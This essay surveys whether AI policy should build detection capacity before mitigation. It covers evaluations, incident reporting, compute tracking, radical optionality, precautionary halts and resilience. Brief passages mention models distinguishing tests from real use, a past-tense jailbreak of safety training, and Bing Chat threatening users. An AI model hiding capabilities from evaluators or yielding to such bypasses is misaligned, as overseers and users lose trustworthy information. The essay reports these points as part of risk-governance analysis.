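# Detection before mitigation in AI risk policy

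## What detection and mitigation mean in AI policy

Governments worried about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence can get better at noticing when a danger is growing (detection) or work to make it smaller (mitigation). The debate over "detection before mitigation" is about whether detection should come first, even where nobody yet has a reliable remedy for what it might find. The order matters because money, expert staff and political attention are limited, and whatever goes to one is unavailable for the other.

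Funding so far is small. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office inside the federal standards agency, tests AI models. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, part of it a loan, and estimates that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, which says it has over 100 technical staff, tests leading models before and after launch and also funds research into mitigation. Its Alignment Project, which funds work on keeping advanced AI safe and under human control, had passed £27 million by February 2026, some of it from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

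Money may be the easiest of these limits to lift. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers.

Detection capacity is the tools, staff and legal powers that let a government or the public learn that an AI risk is growing or has caused harm. Mitigation capacity is the means of reducing a detected risk, from safeguards in a model to limits on its release or development. These means are institutional as well as technical. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have handled technological hazards, counts technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support as parts of the capacity to control a risk. A government may know which safeguard would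 work but lack the authority or political support to impose it.

Remedies differ in how much people must understand about a danger before using them. A specific remedy targets one known danger. For example, a filter that blocks help with biological weapons does not stop a model from deceiving its operators. A general remedy can be used without understanding the particular danger. Delaying a model's release or restricting who may use it holds back all of the model's dangers, including those nobody has thought of, along with all of its benefits.

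Specific remedies therefore depend more on detection, since people have to find a danger before they can design a remedy for it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its published plan for severe risks, follows this order. It defines in advance the capability levels at which a model could become dangerous, but leaves many of the particular safeguards open until a model reaches such a level. Google says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier.

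Detection and mitigation can overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts model testing under risk analysis, incident reporting under governance, and the tracking of computing hardware under mitigation. Hardware tracking belongs to both detection and mitigation, because a government that knows where the chips are is partway to being able to switch them off. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state needs largely the same machinery to steer or slow AI development as to halt it.

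### The instruments of detection

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In this report, the term mostly refers to tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. AI companies run these tests on their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Governments also run tests. According to the House Science Committee (2026), CAISI tests the most advanced American and foreign models. The results go first to the people who decide whether to release the model, and often to the public in a document called a system card. Governments may learn less than they would like. Google says it aims to inform the authorities when a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but Google itself judges whether that has happened.

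Incident reporting starts with what has already gone wrong. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke the limits set for it, and a near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Developers, businesses that use the systems, victims and journalists can supply reports, and regulators and public databases collect them, in some places under new laws. The reports should reveal harms that testing missed. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how tests can miss a problem. Language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks barely differed from those of more reliable models.

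Compute tracking means monitoring the hardware used for AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. A government would receive the raw information from the chip makers, data-centre operators and AI developers that hold it. This information should show who could train a frontier model and where, possibly before the model exists. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. A government can therefore use tracking to detect a large training run far more easily than to detect what people later do with the model.

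### What it means not to know the remedy

"We do not know how to mitigate this" can describe quite different situations, and the case for detection changes with each.

In the worst cases, no remedy exists. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and testers discover a month later that it gives real help to people building weapons. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than they could in a model that stays on a company's servers. Even if the model was never released, Barnett doubts that a state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, since the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. Governments can still defend against the weapons in other ways, such as by controlling the reagents that a biological attack would need. But a test result that could have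 stopped the release a day earlier is now useful only as a warning to others to prepare.

In a less hopeless case, a remedy exists but nobody has shown that it works. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards. It is far from certain that such safeguards hold up against determined users. Researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well current risk management works in the real world, which they attribute partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. In this situation, more is unknown about the safeguard than about the danger, so a serious attempt to break the safeguard, or a record of the misuse that got through it, would help more than another measurement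 of what the model can do.

For some dangers, the only remedy proposed is general and expensive. The usual example is AI systems that can improve AI systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's safety framework requires a halt to further development at the highest level of self-improvement capability until specified safeguards are in place. Barnett describes a halt by states, which would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, limit some kinds of research, and have inspectors from rival countries check all of it.

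In this case, a government would know what to do but not whether the danger justified the drawbacks, which it could learn through detection. It might also doubt that restrictions would work, since Winter and Bullock think restrictions in democracies alone might not lower the overall risk while research continued in authoritarian states.

A general remedy can also stop working over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 4 × 10^24 in three years, and a ban on training runs above 10^25 operations would no longer cover it.

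The remedies available for the same danger can change over time. If a model can help with biological weapons, the company has to rely on an unproven safeguard while the model is on its servers. Once the weights are public, no safeguard inside the model can remedy the danger. The general remedy, not training the model at all, was available only at the start.

### The evidence dilemma and its ancestor

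Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The abilities of the best models improve from month to month, but evidence about their risks comes slowly, and major laws take years to write and carry out. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

Rules based on training compute show how an early measure can become outdated. Some governance schemes place duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold. Developers have since found that they can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. But waiting prolongs exposure to the risk, and the evidence may never become clear. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after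 release. The survey attributes the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that companies do not share, but it adds that commercial pressure and poor coordination between institutions would persist even with better evidence.

The wording of the dilemma changed between the survey's first edition and its 2026 edition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the first edition, which says that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary" and that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly. The 2026 edition says early action may be harmful as well as ineffective, and its executive summary describes the risk of waiting as vulnerability rather than the impossibility of mitigation. Neither version settles what a government should do, and the 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations. The California report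 treats the dilemma as a reason to look into ways of producing evidence, including transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older form of the problem in 1980. In a technology's early stages, people can control it but do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This is because many effects appear only after people have deployed a technology widely and adjusted their behaviour to it. By then, some groups also have an interest in its survival. Something like this is already visible in AI, where a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and fixing a fault in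 one model disrupts the applications that depend on it.

Collingridge's dilemma is closely related to the evidence dilemma, but Collingridge assumed that knowledge improves with time and that control gets harder without becoming impossible. Neither assumption is safe for AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues against the assumption about control. Where failures cascade through a complex system, an early intervention based on limited information may prevent a harm that a later, better-informed one can no longer stop.

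Societies have managed technological risks better than the dilemma alone would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts how industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and only cleaned them up afterwards, a delay that was tolerable as long as nature did not collapse suddenly or irreversibly. Civil aviation and nuclear power have good safety records because competent operators and layers of redundant protection made up for engineers' inability to calculate every path to disaster. The same article places artificial intelligence among the harder cases, technologies so diffuse and loosely defined that they are harder to understand and control.

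Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling argue that his advice went beyond monitoring and constantly searching for error, though readers often reduce it to that. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and manage entrenchment. In his view, detection is useful to the extent that people have kept the decision reversible.

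### The main answers

One answer is that governments should build detection first. Whittlestone and Clark proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments systematically measure AI's capabilities and impacts. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make identifying and studying risks the first objective of regulation in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Governments can then add heavier rules if the evidence supports them, an approach that Winter and Bullock call radical optionality.

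Others would strengthen safeguards and society's defences now, without waiting for better detection. Some would go further, with a licensing regime that lets companies develop only systems they have already proven safe.

A company or government can also decide its response before the warning comes. It names a tripwire, a level of capability that triggers that response, and makes an if-then commitment to have particular safeguards in place before work on the model continues.

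## The case for building detection first

The case for starting with detection is that governments will have to make large decisions about AI but know too little to make them well, and the effort of learning more is far smaller than the harm of deciding badly. Whittlestone and Clark made a version of this argument in 2021, when many worries about AI concerned biased software and faked video. Winter and Bullock made a far more ambitious version in April 2026. In between, Casper and colleagues and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* set out what governments could require companies to reveal.

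### Measuring AI as governments measure inflation

Whittlestone, at Cambridge, and Clark, at the AI company Anthropic, complained that governments learned about AI by calling in experts, which was slow and haphazard. Governments already track inflation and road traffic, and they could do the same for AI. A single measurement can show, for example, whether a product works equally well for everyone. Repeating the measurement, which they call monitoring, shows when the result changes.

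Their fullest example is face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others, and found they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its systems. A year later the American standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. But companies update these products all the time, so a one-off audit soon goes out of date. A standing programme would keep finding new faults and give companies a reason to fix them early. The example makes the proposal look a little stronger than it is, because IBM could reduce the bias once someone had measured it, so detection was most of what was missing.

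The two authors also wanted governments to track the inputs to AI research, such as computing power, data and funding, because these may show progress earlier than the performance of finished systems does. If a government saw AI for attacking computer systems improving faster than AI for defending them, it could move research money to defence. The authors listed five uses for monitoring besides early warning, including checking whether products obey the law, directing research funds and comparing one country's AI industry with another's. A monitoring office would therefore be useful even if no dangerous capability ever appeared.

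Whittlestone and Clark also warned that a government might set up a measurement body that has no link to decision-makers and does not produce the information they need. They advised starting with small pilot projects that meet an existing need in some part of government. They predicted that if governments did nothing, policymakers would keep being surprised and would pass hurried, badly informed laws, while private firms would fund measurement that served their own commercial interests. Something close to that last prediction has come true. According to the California report, by 2025 developers or their contractors were carrying out whatever risk evaluations existed for some prominent models.

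### Making companies produce the evidence

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark asked for no more access than an ordinary customer could get. That level of access would yield less today. Casper and colleagues write that the code, models and methods behind most leading systems were broadly available before 2020, but that developers have since become more selective about what they share. When Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes.

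The California report cites an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they disclosed. They averaged 34% on training data, 31% on what they do to reduce risks and 15% on what happens once people use their models. The report calls for more disclosure in all three areas, as well as on security and pre-release testing.

Developers can only disclose what they know, so the report also calls for more outsiders to look for problems. Companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, and researchers who find flaws risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for this work. The report supports such protection and also supports protecting whistleblowers.

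Its other main proposal is a government system for reporting adverse events, like those for aviation and vaccines. This suits a field with many unknown dangers, because a regulator can ask for reports of harm without first listing every possible cause. According to the report, the cost should be limited, since companies have to report only when something goes wrong. But the government would also have to pay people to read what companies submit. The report cites an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though it argues that the benefits are likely far greater.

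Casper and colleagues recommend many of the same measures, but their reason is distrust of the existing evidence. They think it is skewed because the companies that regulation would affect fund and carry out much of the research, and because some harms are hard to measure or have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded, and engineers neglected the warnings partly because of that record. A government that acts only on harms it has already observed will miss dangers of this kind.

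They also see the demand for more evidence as a familiar tactic. In 1965 a doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy made similar arguments in 1990. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted critics' claim that the evidence on AI was still too limited to justify regulation.

Casper and colleagues answer by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as banning an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as nutrition label rules do for food companies. Ignorance about AI's risks can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because they would reduce that ignorance.

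Their 15 objectives are all of the process kind. One is a national institute to study AI risks. Nine would make developers register or document their work:

- registration of frontier models with the government
- each model's intended behaviour and basic facts such as its size
- the developer's own risk assessments
- risk assessments by independent third parties
- plans to reduce risks to society
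- monitoring after release
- security measures
- computing resources
- procedures for shutting a model down

Regulators would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining objectives are labels on AI-generated content, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By the authors' count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 objectives fully in place. The United States and Britain each had only the national institute.

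Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because an opposing lawyer could later use the documents in court. A duty to document removes the advantage of keeping quiet. It also puts pressure on a company to deal with the risks it has recorded, so Casper and colleagues expect their detection rules to lead to some mitigation too.

They were especially critical of a 2024 article that proposed a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" AI policy. They found its milestones too vague to use and objected that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to industry. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Several of the same people went on to write the California report, which recommends specific disclosure duties similar to the list of 15. People who disagree about when evidence justifies restrictions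 can apparently agree on how to get more of it.

### Radical optionality, premise by premise

Winter and Bullock propose more than gathering evidence. Their strategy, radical optionality, is to avoid overregulating AI for now while building the government's ability to regulate it well if that becomes necessary. The strategy rests on four assumptions.

The first is that there is a real possibility of "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The essay does not defend this claim. Bullock (2026), in a shorter restatement published in July, allows about 15 years and says even a small chance is enough for the argument.

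The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to govern them. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should not yet write detailed rules, which are easy to get wrong and hard to change. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. This is good evidence against writing numbers into statutes but weaker evidence against acting early, since a law that let an agency update the number would have avoided the problem.

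The third assumption is that a technology with major military uses will inevitably come under some government oversight. Even people who think governments overregulated nuclear power do not want private individuals to buy nuclear weapons freely. Winter and Bullock use this assumption to argue to opponents of regulation that, if rules are coming anyway, companies are better off with a competent regulator than with one that panics.

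The fourth reason is that building this competence takes years, so work on detection should start now. Private companies can pay AI experts many times a government salary, and Winter and Bullock describe American government hiring as outdated and inefficient. They think even Britain, whose institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, spends far too little. Passing a law does not build this competence. In the podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026), Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock discuss the danger that Europe will regulate AI without the expertise to enforce its rules.

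These assumptions lead Winter and Bullock to a list of measures that includes reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security at AI companies and faster hiring. They say the burden on companies would be negligible. An abandoned federal reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They admit that audits would be more burdensome, but still consider the burden fairly small.

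They also argue that the same measures would be useful in very different futures. A government would need skilled staff and good information whether it ran its own giant AI project or wanted to keep AI development decentralised. If progress stalled, most of the preparation would be wasted, but little else would be lost. Even people who want to stop AI development need some of the same measures. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026), which favours an international halt, says that the monitoring this requires would also help against misuse. Monitoring a worldwide halt would take far more than these measures, however, so the two camps agree that governments should watch AI companies but disagree about how closely.

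The last argument for building detection first is that it is politically feasible. California and New York have passed transparency laws, whereas Winter and Bullock saw no realistic near-term chance of a treaty banning frontier AI development or a moratorium on data centres. Some people who generally distrust regulation like the approach. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the state's law for leaving room for experimentation while requiring timely disclosure.

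Some detection measures are harder to pass, however. Winter and Bullock themselves say that everyone claims to support more testing of AI models, but that a Senate bill to create a federal evaluation programme has had no serious chance of becoming law. Legislators have found it easier to make companies publish documents than to build a government body that can check them.

A preview web page for Winter and Bullock's essay lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The full essay does not list this as a premise but depends on something like it. The four assumptions support building capacity, but they do not by themselves support holding off on restrictive rules in the meantime, which is the other half of the strategy. To support holding off, the essay relies on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm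 in the long run. Someone who doubts that this will hold for AI could accept all four assumptions and still want restrictions now. Bullock grants that radical optionality does not go far enough for such a person, but thinks they should still prefer it to the status quo.

### Is it worth it if 95% of the money is wasted?

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money spent on a measure is wasted, a 5% chance of some positive impact on such an important transition would justify the cost a thousand times over in expectation.

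If a measure costs C and has a 5% chance of producing a benefit B, its expected benefit is 0.05 × B. This exceeds the cost when B is more than 20 times C, and is a thousand times the cost when B is 20,000 times C. For a testing programme that costs $100 million, those thresholds are $2 billion and $2 trillion.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If the programme works, it would break even by lowering the chance of catastrophe by only 0.002 percentage points. A thousandfold return would require a reduction of 2 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from "some positive impact". The thousandfold claim is exaggerated, but the programme still looks like a bargain compared with spending nothing.

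Usually the money could be spent on something else. Suppose the same $100 million could pay for defences against biological attack. The tests have a 5% chance of averting a $40 billion loss, so their expected value is $2 billion, 20 times their cost. The defences have a 20% chance of averting the same loss, so their expected value is $8 billion. A government that chose the tests because of their high return would be $6 billion worse off in expectation than if it had chosen the defences.

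These numbers are invented, and the tests might be the better choice in a real case. Tests can also make defences more valuable by showing which ones a country needs, a benefit that the formal value of information measures. But the 95% argument does not help a government choose, because it supports anything with a small chance of affecting a huge outcome, including mitigation.

Winter and Bullock could reply that the government should pay for both. That works for money, since $200 million is a small sum for a large country, but not for effort and political capital, which they also want to spend almost without limit. They argue that a bad AI law would be hard to reverse, given that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The same figure suggests that if Congress passes a reporting law, it may not pass another AI law for years. An expert who spends the year measuring what models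 can do also can't use that time to try to break their safeguards.

The argument also fails if the measure can do harm. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of helping, a 6% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, and otherwise has no effect. On average it makes things worse, even if it costs nothing. Winter and Bullock guard against this by limiting their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. But when a policy will probably have no effect, it can be hard to tell whether it is more likely to help or to hurt.

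Detection can do harm. The California report notes that people may take pre-release tests as assurances that a model is safe. Winter and Bullock mention that badly designed reporting duties could slow innovation and that overly broad whistleblower rules could help employees take trade secrets. These risks don't make detection a bad investment, but each measure still needs a justification beyond the importance of AI.

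### Reporting in place of safeguards

Detection might displace mitigation even where there is money for both, because legislators who have passed a reporting law can say they have dealt with AI. The California report discusses a version of this worry called "transparency washing", in which the pursuit of transparency never leads to more substantive change.

California shows how hard this is to test. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies liable if their models caused serious harm. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, he then commissioned the expert report, and its recommendations informed SB 53, the transparency law he signed in 2025.

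Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that SB 53 is not enough for a technology that the law itself treats as potentially catastrophic. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, and quotes Newsom's own remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

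Still, the liability bill had already failed when the transparency bill was introduced, so the later bill did not displace it. The later bill may have reduced the pressure to try again on liability, but nobody can observe what California would have done without it.

Supporters of detection have several replies. The California report describes transparency as a means rather than an end, and calls for a concrete plan for how officials will use what companies disclose. Winter and Bullock would follow reporting duties with outside audits. Casper and colleagues go furthest, since they expect that having to document risks will itself make companies more careful. Their argument is most convincing where a company knows of a safeguard and has not bothered to use it, because courts and bad publicity can push a company to adopt a safeguard only if one exists.

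### Companies' interests and governments' powers

AI companies seem fairly comfortable with this agenda. Winter and Bullock report that OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested a larger role for CAISI, that some leading companies have asked for auditing requirements, and that none objected to the basic idea of the federal reporting rule. Companies that want to avoid limits on their products may be happy for governments to spend years measuring those products.

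Casper and colleagues are aware of this danger and argue that their rules differ from a call for more research. A company can call for more research and carry on as before while others do it, but their rules would make it hand over documents now, including some it would rather keep private. Bullock adds that if public demand for regulation surges, companies may prefer a government that can respond in a competent and targeted way, which could suit the public too.

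A better test of the objection is what happens to the parts of a detection law that could embarrass companies. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. The last change excludes some near misses, which can give warning before anyone gets hurt. While the bill was pending, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described it as watered down and reported that tech companies were still quietly pushing back. If companies resisted even this bill, they cannot be entirely happy with detection laws. But a legislature that wants to avoid a fight with them may pass a law that detects less.

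Other critics fear the government more than the companies. An agency with new powers may look for reasons to use them, or officials may turn them against political opponents. Casper and colleagues respond to a milder worry, that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. They say that if it does, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. Their reply does not address officials who act in bad faith.

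Winter and Bullock take seriously the risk that officials will act in bad faith. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they say officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company over a contract negotiation. They therefore leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals and suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also argue that testing models and hiring experts give officials little they could abuse. This seems right for most of their proposals. Their other safeguard, oversight by Congress and the White House, is less reassuring if the White House is the source of the abuse.

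### When to use the option

Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but they do not say what would make it clear. Bullock admits he cannot promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become so advanced that regulating it is a national security imperative.

Their own point about lead times makes this a serious gap. They warn that if governments start building capacity only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. A regulator with that capacity would see the danger sooner, but it could still act too late if it waited for the danger to become unmistakable. It would also be setting the kind of high standard of proof that Casper and colleagues warn against.

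It is also unclear what options a government would have. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for being able to hold AI development back if stronger evidence of danger arrives. Most of Winter and Bullock's concrete measures would help a government notice such evidence, but few would let it stop anything. They accept that the worst scenarios call for quick, decisive executive action, but leave out the emergency powers that would allow it, because those powers could be abused. A government could adopt their whole list, discover that a model was dangerous and still have to ask the legislature for the power to intervene.

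If-then commitments could fill part of this gap, and Winter and Bullock include them among the flexible rules a regulator might use. The legislature would approve the response before the warning came, so officials would not need a new law during a crisis and would have less discretion to abuse. But the essay does not propose a particular trigger. To set one, a government would have to decide now how much danger is too much, and radical optionality postpones that decision.

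## The case for mitigation that does not wait for better detection

Winter and Bullock would delay restrictions until the need for them is clear. Two other groups want to reduce AI's dangers without waiting, for nearly opposite reasons. Supporters of the precautionary position fear irreversible harm, so they would restrict AI before anyone has proved it dangerous. Supporters of the resilience position doubt that restrictions can hold for long. They expect capable AI to spread and want society to be able to withstand the consequences.

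### Restriction before proof

The precautionary argument is that a government can later lift a needless restriction on AI, though it gives up some benefits in the meantime, but may never recover from a catastrophe it allows. Irreversibility is not enough by itself, because the argument also depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how likely people are to see it coming.

Suppose that halting AI development causes a loss of 1 unit, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, and the chance of catastrophe without a halt is 10%. If the government waits, with a 50% chance of a warning in time to halt, its expected loss is 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100), or about 5, compared with 1 for halting now. Waiting has the lower expected loss only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 91%. But if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss from waiting is never higher than the loss from halting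 now, even with no chance of a warning.

These numbers are invented, and the 91% holds only if a halt always works. If a halt worked only half the time, the figure would fall to about 82%. Still, the example shows how two people who agree that the harm is irreversible can disagree about precaution. It also shows that better detection makes waiting safer.

MIRI, a research nonprofit, thinks the chance of catastrophe is high and human extinction is a serious possibility on the present course. Even so, in its 2025 research agenda it calls on countries to build an "Off Switch" first rather than halt immediately. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery to stop dangerous AI development on demand. Countries would use it when there was political will for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. The moratorium would last until researchers were justifiably confident that work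 could safely resume, which might take decades.

MIRI argues that even people who doubt its forecast should want humanity to be able to stop AI development. Its plan, the Off Switch, is close to radical optionality because both prepare for a decision without making it, but the Off Switch would also give governments the means to stop development. MIRI admits that its plan would be difficult to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and is "not a complete strategy".

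In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to restrict advanced AI without waiting for political will to build up. Some people in industry and government were already calling for a pause on the most advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar explain in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the bill would ban superintelligent AI. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. A company that broke the ban or the pause would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law.

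Under a reporting law, companies keep building while officials hire staff and study the evidence, whereas this bill's pause would require them to stop until the officials were ready. That gives companies a strong reason to want a competent agency quickly, but ordinary delays in government hiring could also hold up the whole industry.

### Precaution still has to say what to restrict

The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part could cover models already on sale, depending on how broad the range must be and which humans the AI is compared with. To enforce any part of the definition, officials would have to test what models can do.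 The bill therefore requires the new agency to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycle.

MIRI's plan also needs detection. Its open research questions include which computing hardware governments would have to monitor during a halt, and how they could tell that nobody was using known hardware to break it. A precautionary government therefore still needs detection, but it can settle for an easier kind. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs would need to find out whether someone was running one, not whether the resulting model would be dangerous. The drawback is that such a ban is cruder, and would stop harmless projects and miss dangerous ones below the size limit.

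A milder form of precaution is already in use. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess its capabilities. This was a general mitigation, requested before the test results were in. The public release followed in July 2026.

### Preparing for whichever threat arrives

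Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what models can do. Two of them compared AI in this respect to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Kapoor and colleagues think the industry's strongest critics and many AI chief executives both wrongly assume that capabilities will determine what happens to society, so the critics focus on slowing capabilities down. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence.

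Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) explain in more detail how such defences would work in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They divide the path from an AI capability to harm into five steps: someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use does initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two steps, while what they call adaptation acts on the last three.

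The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' names and contact details. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and giving very few of them access to sensitive files. And it can limit the damage from a successful theft, for instance by keeping some false documents on its servers so that the thief cannot trust what was stolen.

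Their main reason for working on these later steps is that falling training costs make the earlier ones harder to control. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A government trying to police every model at a fixed level of capability would have to watch more and more people. Restrictions also block good uses. If a model refuses questions about viruses to stop terrorists, students and medical researchers can't get answers either.

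MIRI's serious objection is that some new technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against, so heavy spending on defence might still fail. Bengio and colleagues consider the balance between attack and defence uncertain, and describe current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". The balance probably differs from one danger to another, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while vaccines take much longer to distribute.

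Resilience has at least attracted money. Within months of starting its resilience programme, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, over eight times CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* compares building resilience to adding the layers of protection that made household electricity safe. The foundation's ties to OpenAI are a reason for some caution, because resilience suits an AI company well. Hospitals, banks and governments do most of the work, and the company's products stay on the market.

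### Which protections need a warning

Backup power keeps a hospital running after a storm or a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI carried out the attack, so it helps even without any warning about AI. Drills for restarting a power grid, which Bernardi and colleagues suggest, are useful for the same reason.

Patching software requires a little more information. Someone has to find the flaw before anyone can fix it, but they do not need to know which AI model might exploit it, or whether any model can. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could use the best models to find and fix flaws before weaker, more widely available models can exploit them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put this head start at six to seven months for open-weight models. That is long enough to repair a web browser but perhaps not the control system of a water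 plant.

Screening DNA orders is another protection that can start now. Laboratories can buy made-to-order DNA, and a supplier that checks the sequence and the customer may stop someone from assembling a pathogen. The check is the same whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat such screening as prevention and discuss detection separately.

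A supplier that only looks for known pathogens could miss a new one. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points out that scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses, and urges governments to build layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons are undeniably possible. So suppliers can begin screening without waiting for a warning, but they will need to know what AI can design to keep their screening up to date.

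Other protections make sense only after something has happened or someone has seen it coming. A country should not rerun an election without strong evidence of manipulation. A laboratory cannot make a vaccine against a particular engineered virus until it knows what the virus is. An AI company has to notice a dangerous customer before it can cut off their access.

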